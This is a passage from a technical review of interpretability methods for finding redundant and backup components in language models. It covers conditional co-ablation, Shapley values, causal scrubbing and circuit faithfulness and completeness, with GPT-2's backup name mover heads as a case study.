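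The method gets weaker as redundancy increases, since ten interchangeable detectors would all be absent in only one run in 1,024. It also takes many evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the original experiments used 5,000 for each block of three layers, and searching one block at a time would miss a backup in a later block. That paper's own method ignores interactions. With 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, it found five heads important for arithmetic problems about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. However, the test scored both methods by how much accuracy fell when the researchers ablated the five heads, and a method can do well on that test without finding any backups.

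### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher who already suspects that something replaces a particular set of components can ask a narrower question. Gong and colleagues remove that set, *S*, and rank every other component by how much its ablation effect grows. If *z*<sub>M</sub> stands for the model's logits after ablating *M*, the score for a component *u* is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

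The function 𝓔 measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. It ignores a shift common to all logits, which wouldn't affect the probabilities. Because 𝓔 doesn't require knowing the right answer, a component also scores highly if removing it after *S* is gone would improve the answer.

Subtracting the second term matters because many components are important whether or not *S* is present. What remains has a simple relation to the Möbius terms. The change in *u*'s effect on the logits is the sum of every interaction that includes *u* and at least one member of *S*. For the three detectors, with *S* containing *A* and *B*, this sum for *C* is

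$$I_{AC}+I_{BC}+I_{ABC},$$

which is 0 + 0 + 1 with a cap of 1, and 1 + 1 − 1 with a cap of 2. A researcher therefore gets the total without measuring the separate terms, although terms of opposite sign can cancel.

Scoring *n* candidates takes 2*n* + 2 runs. For the IOI circuit, with 141 candidate heads and three heads in *S*, this comes to 283 runs excluding the clean run, while measuring only the pairwise interactions takes 567 on the same count. Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one GPU, using 48 prompts.

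The result depends on which components *S* contains. If the cap is 1 and *S* contains only *A*, then *B* scores zero because *C* can still supply the answer, and *C* scores zero because *B* can. *S* therefore has to include every member of the redundant set except the candidate. Gong and colleagues treat the choice of *S* as a separate problem. Denoising could help choose *S* when the detectors are parallel.

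### The proof about intact-model scores

Gong and colleagues use a small example to prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup. It has a signal *q*, which is 1 when *S* is present and 0 when it is not, a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*. Both *b* and *n* have an activation of 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w,$$

where *w* is some direction in the logits. While *q* is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* does. Ablating *b* changes nothing, the gradient with respect to *b* is zero, and its activation matches that of *n*, so any score computed from these three measurements gives both components the same value. When *q* is 0, the bracket equals *b*. Ablating *b* now removes *w*, and ablating *n* still changes nothing.

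Gong and colleagues call *b* perfectly dormant, but its activation is 1 throughout. For values of 0 and 1, the bracket equals min(1, *q* + *b*), so their example is the parallel toy network, where a saturated reader hides *b*. The proof doesn't cover denoising, which would distinguish *b* from *n*. If *q* and *b* are both 0 in the corrupted run, restoring *b* brings back *w*, while restoring *n* does nothing. The conclusion is stronger for a reactive backup, because denoising misses that too.

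The score itself doesn't distinguish the two kinds of redundancy. With *A* as the removed set, the toy networks and the mixed network give these losses:

| Experiment | Parallel | Reactive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate *B*, *A* intact: loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate *B* after removing *A*: further loss | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Growth in *B*'s effect | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Freeze *B* after removing *A*: further loss | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

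(The actual score squares the effects, which doesn't change values of 0 and 1.) Growth shows that *B* can stand in for *A*, and the freezing test in the last row shows whether *B* had to change its output to do so.

### Results beyond the documented backups

Conditional co-ablation ranks the known backup heads of the IOI circuit well above most other heads. To test the method where nobody had labelled the backups, Gong and colleagues ablated a set of heads *S* in GPT-2 small, then froze one candidate head at a time to measure how much of the damage each had repaired. They tested four sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) with three prompt templates for each, and they computed the scores and measured the repairs on separate prompts.

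Growth and repair were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was about 0.2 for the name movers and induction heads, and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. This may be partly because most heads do almost nothing in either test, so their ranks are mostly noise. Parallel redundancy may also weaken the correlation. In the toy networks, a parallel partner has high growth and no repair, so the two measures should disagree wherever the redundancy is parallel.

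The second test covered eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In each, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as *S*, added the ten heads with the highest growth, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they added ten random heads instead.

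This is good evidence that the score picks heads that matter for the task, but weaker evidence that it picks backups. The test counts total damage, so a method that simply selects important heads will also do well. Ranking heads by their single-ablation effect produced more damage than the score did in three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B. A gradient method (GradDrop) also did slightly better than the score on average, at 6.9 times the random baseline compared with 6.7. A more specific test would subtract the damage from ablating the ten added heads while *S* is intact.

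### Groups that are active together

Both methods so far need many ablations to find a group. We can run fewer by first grouping components that are active on the same inputs, then ablating only those groups. If one upstream signal drives several detectors, their activations will rise and fall together as the input changes, so co-activation is evidence of a shared cause. But this method misses a reactive backup like *B* in the reactive toy network, which is inactive on every intact run.

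Components activated by the same cause may also have different effects. For example, the injected concept vector in Gemma activated many features whose ablation did not change the answer. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, lists three possible explanations for a group of heads that are active together. The heads may jointly carry out a function, share an upstream driver but contribute little or redundantly to the output, or all add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels.

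Xu clustered the heads of three language models with about a billion active parameters or fewer per token, using 2,000 inputs for each experiment:

1. Record the largest attention weight each head gives to any position, as a measure of how focused it is.
2. Mark the head as "on" for inputs where this value is above its own median, and "off" for the rest.
3. Fit a model that predicts each head's state from the states of all the others, and cluster heads that predict one another strongly.
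4. Zero-ablate one promising cluster and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

Four clusters in two ordinary transformers, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, passed. The clearest was a set of ten early heads in OLMo. Ablating them on natural text raised the loss by 1.44 nats and cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating any of the random sets slightly lowered the loss. A cluster of 25 heads spread over seven layers of Pythia passed only weakly. Ablating it raised the loss by 2.69 nats, but ablating random sets from the same layers raised it by 1.47 nats on average.

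The cluster that failed came from OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel MLP blocks. On natural text, the heads formed no recognisable clusters until Xu separated the inputs by which blocks they used. One group of inputs then produced a cluster of 22 heads with a shared pattern of activity, and the clustering was clearly stronger than in random divisions of the same inputs. Yet ablating these heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the inputs where Xu had found the cluster and by 1.25 on the others, so they were not helping the model predict the next token.

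Attention patterns were also unreliable during training. Early in Pythia's training, heads that would later copy information from the previous token already attended to it strongly, but ablating them did no damage.

Xu's test can confirm that a group matters, but not that its members are redundant, because it doesn't compare the joint loss with the separate losses. Xu does claim to have found redundancy in one Pythia cluster. Ablating it lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05, and Xu infers that later layers rebuilt most of the lost contribution. The arithmetic doesn't require this. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the correct token's logit:

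$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

The loss rose by only 0.05 while the second term fell by 3.00, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits that dominate the sum therefore dropped almost as far as the correct one. A shift common to all tokens can produce this pattern without any repair by later layers. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the ablation did some harm, but showing compensation would require measuring the later layers' contributions.

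### Averaging over every subset

Another response to interactions is to average over them. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, score a component by what it adds to every possible subset of the others. If *V*(*R*) is the network's performance with only the components in *R* intact, and *N* is the full set, then the Shapley value of component *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{R\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(R\cup\{i\})-V(R)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|R|}}.$$

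This is the average rise in performance when *i* is restored, taken over every order in which the components could be restored one at a time. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. The values add up to the total rise in performance from restoring all the components, interchangeable components get equal values, and a component that never changes performance gets zero.

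Two redundant detectors therefore split the credit. Whichever returns first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each is first half the time, so both get ½. Unlike single ablation, the Shapley value gives neither of them zero. But ½ is also the value for components that are not redundant at all:

| Network | Output with *A* only | With *B* only | With both | Shapley value of each | Smallest gain from *A* | Gain from *A* alone | Largest gain from *A* |
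|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reactive | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output is (*A* + *B*)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Output needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first case to prove that Shapley values can't detect redundancy. *MinShap* (2026) makes a related point about choosing input features for a statistical model, where a feature that adds nothing once the others are known can still get a positive Shapley value. It replaces the Shapley average with a measure meant to capture what a feature adds beyond the rest.

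Aghilar and colleagues use three numbers for each component instead of one (the table's last three columns). They call the component's smallest gain its unique contribution. Its redundancy is the gain from the component alone minus the smallest gain, and its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from the component alone. These numbers are enough to distinguish redundant, additive and jointly necessary components, but not the parallel network from the reactive one, because those two networks have the same outputs for every combination of missing components.

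In a large network, averaging over removal orders may give redundant components very little credit. Suppose a network works normally until a tenth of its components are missing and then fails completely. If components are removed in random order, removing one with a unique job does measurable damage only if it is among the first tenth removed, which has a probability of 1/10. Removing one of two redundant detectors does measurable damage only if both are among the first tenth and it is removed second, which has a probability of 1/200. The redundant detector therefore gets a twentieth of the unique component's credit instead of half.

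Ghorbani and Zou make the same assumption when they save computation by counting any contribution as zero once performance has fallen below a threshold. They estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Mean-ablating the top 20 lowered accuracy from 74% to 8%. They also trained a smaller classifier with dropout, which encourages redundancy. Its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero, and it lost less accuracy when they removed its highest-valued filters, though removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

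### When a large ablation breaks the model

Joint ablation can be hard to interpret because removing many components will damage almost any behaviour. If removing them together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, the model may have stopped working, even if the components were not compensating for one another.

The usual control is to remove a random set of the same size. Removing 20 random filters from Inception-v3 didn't change its accuracy, so the collapse in Ghorbani and Zou's experiment wasn't due to the number of filters removed. But this control is easy to pass, because removing random components usually does little. A stricter control draws the random set from the same layers, as Xu did for Pythia's 25-head cluster. The number of random sets matters too. With only five, the tested group would do more damage than all of them one time in six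 by chance, and this probability stays the same however many standard deviations separate the group from their average.

A stricter control ablates sets of heads that match the three name movers in the damage they cause as well as in number. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the name movers in lost logit difference, overall change to the output and depth in the network, then repeated conditional co-ablation with each set as *S*. The known backups ranked slightly worse than chance on average. They should have ranked high if any disturbance of that size made them look more important.

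Another check is whether the model's predictions change on text unrelated to the task, since they should hardly change if a joint ablation removes only one mechanism. Ablating the name movers and the eight heads with the highest growth gave a KL divergence of 0.14 on unrelated text, compared with 0.24 when the eight were chosen at random. Eight heads chosen by GradDrop did much more damage to the IOI task, leaving the model right on 18% of prompts instead of 78%, but their divergence on unrelated text was 0.47, so the larger loss on the task was partly general damage.

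Normalisation may also distort the scores, because removing several heads at once can rescale everything that remains. Gong and colleagues held the normalisation's scale at its values from the intact model and scored the heads again. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average for other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had inflated the scores of irrelevant heads more than those of the backups. Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbances are a comparable control for vision models.

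Ablating more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit together, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, and noising them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is noised, they push the model towards the wrong name, and noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The loss from a joint ablation therefore includes the effect of the remaining components processing inputs they would never normally receive. To attribute the loss to the ablated set alone, a researcher would need to check whether the remaining components now push the model towards a wrong answer.

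## Causal scrubbing and tests of circuit completeness

To test components that seem to do a job, a researcher can ablate them, or can disturb all the others and check whether the behaviour survives. Lawrence Chan and colleagues set out a strict form of the second test in *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. A hypothesis about how a network works implies that certain activations could be swapped for activations from other inputs without affecting the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all those swaps at once and measures how much of the performance remains.

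### The algorithm

A hypothesis has three parts: the network written as a graph of computations, a simpler graph of what the network supposedly computes (the interpretation), and a map from each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. Any part of the network that the map leaves out counts as unimportant. The test then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
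2. For each important input to the output node, draw another example from the dataset for which the matching interpretation node has the same value as it does for the reference input. Compute the component on that example, applying steps 2 and 3 to its own inputs in turn.
3. For the unimportant inputs to the same node, draw one more example with no restriction, and use the values these components take when the intact network runs on it.
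4. Compute the output from this mixture and score it against the correct answer for the reference input.
5. Repeat many times and average.

The result usually appears as a percentage of the loss recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

Here *L*<sub>shuffled</sub> is the loss after randomly re-pairing the model's outputs with the correct answers. Redwood tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One hypothesis specified what three attention heads compute and where two of them get their information. It recovered 88%. Adding details about the third head lowered this to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail.

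### "Only *A* matters" in the toy networks

Suppose *X* is 1 in half of the examples, and the hypothesis is that only *A* matters and that *A* represents *X*. Step 2 always gives *A* its correct value, because the replacement example must have the same value of *X*. *B* gets its value from a random example.

In the parallel network, the resampled *B* is 1 half the time. The output is still correct when *X* is 1, but when *X* is 0 the resampled *B* can wrongly turn it on. Accuracy falls to 75%. Shuffled answers would be right 50% of the time, so the hypothesis recovers half of the performance above chance. In the reactive network, *B* is 0 on every natural input, so resampling it changes nothing and accuracy stays at 100%. In the mixed network, *B* writes 0.3 when *X* is 1, and scrubbing detects only that part of its role.

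| Scrubbing with "only *A* matters" | Parallel | Reactive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that a resampled *B* can take | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 or 0.3 |
| Average error, both values of *X* scored | 0.25 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Average error, only *X* = 1 scored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scrubbing catches the omission in the parallel network only because *B* fires when it shouldn't. If the researcher scores only the cases where *X* is 1, *A* keeps the output at 1 and the hypothesis passes. This is easy to do by accident because the published algorithm draws reference inputs and replacements from the same dataset. If that dataset contains only examples with *X* = 1, every swap replaces a value with an identical one, and even the hypothesis that neither component matters will pass. A dataset for testing redundancy therefore needs examples where the shared cause is absent.

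The score also depends on how step 3 samples the unimportant inputs. Suppose the parallel network had a third detector, *C*, which the hypothesis also left out. If *B* and *C* take their values from the same random example, as in the published algorithm, accuracy is still 75%. If they take them from separate examples, at least one fires three-quarters of the time, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. In an appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, Chan and colleagues treat both as reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. They chose shared sampling partly to preserve some of the normal correlations between activations.

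This choice matters even more for the reactive network, where *B* = *X*(1 − *A*) stays at 0 because its two inputs always agree. If a researcher rewrote the hypothesis so that *B*'s copies of *X* and *A* came from separate examples, *B* would fire a quarter of the time. Because this network has no cap, the output would be too high by 1 each time *B* fired (1 instead of 0, or 2 instead of 1), and accuracy would fall to 75%. The test would then reveal the backup, but it would do so with a combination of values that no natural input produces.

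### Whether passing is a mistake

Redwood's stated aim was to test whether the information in a component matters "for our current model", not whether deleting the component would have an effect. By that standard, the claim that "only *A* matters" should pass for the reactive network, because *B* carries no information on any natural input and the claim correctly describes how the intact network gets its answers. The claim doesn't cover what happens when *A* is ablated, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict the result.

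The parallel network's pass is more misleading when only *X* = 1 is scored, because "only *A* matters" and "only *B* matters" both pass, as they do with path patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) classes causal scrubbing as a test of whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, and each detector is sufficient on its own.

Resampling can also avoid triggering a backup that zero ablation would activate. The appendix describes a model, trained with dropout, that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but falls back on M3 when dropout removes M2. Zero ablation of M2 gives the rest of the model the same input as dropout, so M3 takes over and M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives it a plausible but wrong value, and performance drops. In a simple version, a component writes +1 or −1, and a backup supplies the answer only when it reads 0. Resampling never produces a 0, so the backup stays off and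 the answer is wrong half the time. Resampling doesn't help with the reactive toy network, where 0 is one of *A*'s natural values.

### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can pass a false hypothesis for reasons unrelated to redundancy. In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, the task is to report whether two random bits differ, and the model returns the first bit, which is right half the time. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit recovers 100% of the loss. Swapping the first bit corrects the model's answer on some inputs and makes it wrong on others, and these changes cancel out in the average loss. The post recommends checking the loss on individual inputs, and Redwood's researchers told its authors that they had started doing this.

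Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the originals would also expose this kind of cancellation. Chan and colleagues preferred the average loss because comparing outputs requires the hypothesis to explain random noise in the model as well as its performance. In the comments on the *Pitfalls* post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood suggested searching for the set of permitted swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst, instead of making every permitted swap.

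Neither remedy would find the missing *B* in the toy networks. In the reactive network, every permitted swap gives *B* the value 0, so the worst case equals the average. In the parallel network with *X* = 1, the output is 1 on every input under every swap.

A coarse hypothesis can hide redundancy too. If one node stands for *A* and *B* together and passes on *X*, the hypothesis scores 100% in both networks. The *Pitfalls* post makes the general point that scrubbing can't distinguish two mechanisms with the same inputs and outputs unless the hypothesis breaks them into parts.

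The compute required is another obstacle. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that a branching network has exponentially many paths, each of which needs part of a forward pass. ACDC therefore tests only simple hypotheses, in which a path either matters or doesn't.

Redwood's researchers also came to doubt what the scores mean. A few months after publication, one of them wrote that it was unclear whether a score of 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. Shlegeris later wrote that the poor scores were one reason the team stopped working on interpretability, and that researchers should instead judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that scrubbing had worked fairly well on very small models, and that an existing explanation of how a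 network does modular arithmetic had held up well.

### Faithfulness

Most circuit studies use a simpler test than causal scrubbing. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs about as well as the full model when they mean-ablate everything outside it. Their IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of that study, later scrubbed the same circuit, allowing the MLP layers to act on any path within it. The average logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 2.13. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name the higher logit almost a fifth of the time.

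Faithfulness can vary a great deal even without a change of method as large as this. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the IOI circuit under several reasonable variations:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with connections ablated at specific token positions, had a median well above 100%.
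- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating every token position, instead of sparing the ones the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing one average by the other.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

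Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In one of their examples, a tiny compiled transformer, a connection carries only token positions. The circuit has to include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but can omit it under resample ablation, which preserves the information because positions are the same on every input. All three search methods they tested recovered the correct circuit perfectly when the search used the same ablation that defined the circuit. The scores are therefore usable only with a description of how the researcher obtained them.

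The toy networks also show that a circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score for a behaviour it plays no part in. To test whether *B* alone is a faithful circuit, a researcher ablates *A*. In the reactive network, this turns on *B*, the dormant backup, and the output stays at 1. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, say activation patching assumes that a patch does not activate dormant circuits. They argue that faithfulness and completeness scores can't establish a causal claim unless researchers state such assumptions. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section for them, though the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Causal scrubbing rejects the *B*-only explanation because *B* is 0 on natural inputs, so the output follows the randomly resampled *A*.

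### Completeness

A faithful circuit may leave out a redundant part, so Wang and colleagues added a second criterion. Let *C* be the circuit, *M* the full model and *F* the average logit difference. For any set *K* of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big|.$$

The researcher removes the same set of components, *K*, from the circuit and from the full model, then compares their performance. If the circuit is complete, the difference is small for every choice of *K*. If a component outside the circuit can take over the function of *K*, the full model will keep working while the circuit fails.

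In the table, "circuit {*A*}" means the network with everything except *A* ablated.

| Test | Parallel | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing, "only *A* matters": accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Scrubbing, "only *B* matters": accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Circuit {*A*}, *X* = 1: output | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {*B*}, *X* = 1: output | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {*A*} with *A* removed, *X* = 1: output | 0 | 0 |
| Full network with *A* removed, *X* = 1: output | 1 | 1 |
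| Incompleteness of {*A*} for *K* = {*A*} | 1 | 1 |

The completeness test detects the missing *B* in both networks, which neither faithfulness nor scrubbing does. But it gives both networks the same score, so it can't show whether *B* was already contributing or switched on after *A* was removed. The researcher still has to record *B*'s output or freeze it to find out.

The criterion is also useful in real models. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, while their own circuit's was 0.46 away, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler circuit. Removing whole classes of heads, or random sets of heads, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The effects of its two omissions may have partly cancelled out, since leaving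 out the negative name movers, which suppress the answer, raises the logit difference. Chan and colleagues warn that causal scrubbing can also overestimate an explanation that ignores such heads.

Checking every *K* is impractical because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads and a greedy search for the worst case. Only the greedy search found large scores for their circuit. A good result from a limited search therefore shows only that the subsets tested didn't expose a gap.

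### Removing the whole circuit at once

Several later studies define completeness differently, by removing the entire circuit from the model and checking whether the behaviour collapses. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this removal reduced accuracy to 0.0% for 69 of the 75 circuits found in five Pythia models, and to 0.44% for the other six.

This is a much weaker test for redundancy, because it tries only *K* = *C*. Suppose a component *D* reads the sum of *A* and *B*, and the output needs *D*. A circuit containing *A* and *D* omits *B*, but removing the whole circuit also removes *D*, so the output collapses and the circuit looks complete. Removing only *A* from both the circuit and the full model would reveal the omission. The IOI circuit has the same problem with upstream components. The backup name movers rely on S-inhibition heads, so removing those heads along with the name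 movers could disable the backups too.

### Searching in both directions

A researcher can also try to include the redundant parts from the start. Because noising and denoising miss different gates, Chen and colleagues combined the two in three existing search methods. In ACDC, they added the damage from corrupting a connection in the clean run to the change from restoring it in the corrupted run, and dropped the connection only if the total was small. In EAP, a gradient method, they added the estimates from the two runs. In EdgePruning, which learns a weight for each connection, they learned one set of weights with noising and another with denoising, then averaged them.

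They tested the searches on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model noticeably more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gain was largest for EAP, as expected, because gradient methods are the worst at finding OR inputs. Because the test removes the whole circuit, it shows that the combined circuits contain more of what the model relies on, but not that they contain every redundant partner.

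The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen's team repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the combined search lowered the average count by 21.8 for ACDC, 4.7 for EAP and 89.6 for EdgePruning. Two such circuits can differ by at most 2,000 connections, so the improvements are modest. Chen and colleagues attribute them to keeping all the inputs to an OR gate instead of an arbitrary one. That is plausible, but averaging two separately learned sets of weights would make EdgePruning's results more consistent even in a model without OR gates.

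Faithfulness improved for EAP but hardly changed for ACDC and EdgePruning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. Such a small change is expected if the added connections are redundant, since a circuit with one input to an OR gate already reproduces the output.

In the parallel toy network, the combined search keeps both *A* and *B* because of their denoising scores. In the reactive network, *B* scores 0 in both directions, so no combination of the two scores will keep it. The search can find a dormant backup only if it runs while *A* is ablated.

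*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tried something close to this. After finding a circuit for the distinction between living and non-living things, the researchers removed its connections and repeated the gradient-based search on what remained. In all four models, the new circuits had almost no faithfulness. The paper notes that a backup might still exist if it were spread over many connections or appeared only on different data. Removing the entire circuit could also have disabled any backup that relied on part of it. Removing one group of components at a time and searching again after each removal would avoid that problem.

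## Which kind of redundancy GPT-2's backup name movers show

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Every type of head in the IOI circuit seemed to have several copies, so they mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then ran path patching on the ablated model to find the heads that now directly affected the logits, and called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers.

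This procedure picks out heads that matter after the ablation, whether or not the ablation changed their output, so a head that had been writing "Mary" all along would also qualify. The eight heads also behave differently from one another. Four attend to "Mary" and copy it, as the name movers do. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and copies that, and L9H7 attends to the second "John".

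Three studies from 2026 returned to these heads, and their conclusions sound incompatible. Gong and colleagues describe a dormant branch that takes over when the name movers fail. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues find that three of the four heads most like name movers barely interact with the name movers at all. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backup is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. But the studies removed different things and measured different quantities:

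| Study | Heads removed | Replacement value | Measured for the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three name movers | Mean over sentences with three unrelated names | Direct effect after the removal |
| Gong and colleagues | Three name movers | Zero | Direct contribution before and after, and the loss from freezing |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Three name movers | Output on one sentence with three unrelated names | Loss from ablating each head, before and after |
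| Ahmad and colleagues | L9H6 and L9H9 only | A dose between the head's own value and its value with the names swapped | Loss from patching each head, at every dose |

The measured loss also depends on the ablation method and the prompts. In Gong's experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, about twice the percentage drop that Wang's team saw. The two percentages don't conflict, because Gong's team used zero ablation and a single sentence template, while Wang's used mean ablation and 15 templates, on which the intact model's logit difference averaged 3.56.

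### The eight heads as a group

Gong and colleagues added up what each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups were already active in the intact model, writing more than a fifth as much as the name movers did. They supplied less than half of the compensation, and the other 133 heads together changed by slightly more than the backups did.

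Those 133 include the negative name movers, which probably account for much of the change. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the negative head L10H7 raised the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers were intact, but lowered it by 0.27 after they were removed. That swing of 1.52 is larger than the combined changes for all eight backups.

To find out how much the backups' own response matters, Gong and colleagues froze them at their intact outputs after ablating the name movers. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Combining this with their joint ablations gives five conditions:

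| Name movers | Backups | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 2.57 |
| Intact | Ablated | 2.27 |
| Ablated | Free to respond | 2.29 |
| Ablated | Frozen at intact outputs | 1.72 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 1.27 |

Ablating the backups reduces performance by 0.30 when the name movers are intact and by 1.02 when they are removed, so the interaction between the two groups is 0.72. Freezing the backups' outputs eliminates 0.57 of this, so about four-fifths of the interaction is reactive compensation. The remaining 0.15 comes from the backups' unchanged outputs becoming more important, as parallel detectors' outputs would if the reader saturated. That remainder is small compared with the uncertainty, since the freezing result alone varied by 0.09 between sets of prompts. Later components could also have produced some of it.

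Ablating all eleven heads together caused damage of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Almost all of the excess came from the interaction between the groups. Ablating the three name movers together caused damage of 0.28, against 0.30 for the sum of the three single ablations, so on average they did not mask one another's effects.

Freezing the backups lowered performance by 0.57, about half the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had risen. The two numbers can differ because other components could still respond. For example, when the backups write less of the answer, a negative head in the last layer has less to suppress.

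### A gradual response

Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter to see whether the backups switch on abruptly. The size of the backups' outputs rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0%. The loss from ablating a backup rose just as steadily, from 0.047 to 0.104, while randomly chosen heads showed no such increase. These are averages, so individual heads could still switch on abruptly at different levels and together produce a smooth curve.

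The group's direct contribution tripled but the outputs grew by only 15%, so most of the change must be in what the heads write. L10H6, for instance, already puts 29% of its attention on "Mary" in the intact model but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the ablation it contributes 0.21.

Ahmad and colleagues also found a graded response when they varied the dose of L9H6 and L9H9 on 300 pairs of prompts. Of the ten heads on their list that lie in later layers, where the change can reach them, seven followed the dose law. All seven had negative slopes, so they contributed more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakened. At two intermediate doses that the team had left out of the fit, only two of 40 measurements fell more than two standard errors from the fitted lines.

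Only four of the seven heads that passed are among Wang's eight backups: L11H2, L10H2, L11H9 and L10H10. The others are the name mover L10H0, the negative head L10H7, and L11H6, which Ahmad's team lists as a backup although it is not one of the eight. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by L11H2 at −0.13. Two more of Wang's backups, L10H1 and L10H6, had slopes too close to zero to count. The tenth head, the negative name mover L11H10, had a curved response, but it became linear when the researchers also controlled L10H7. With a different reference run, all ten heads passed.

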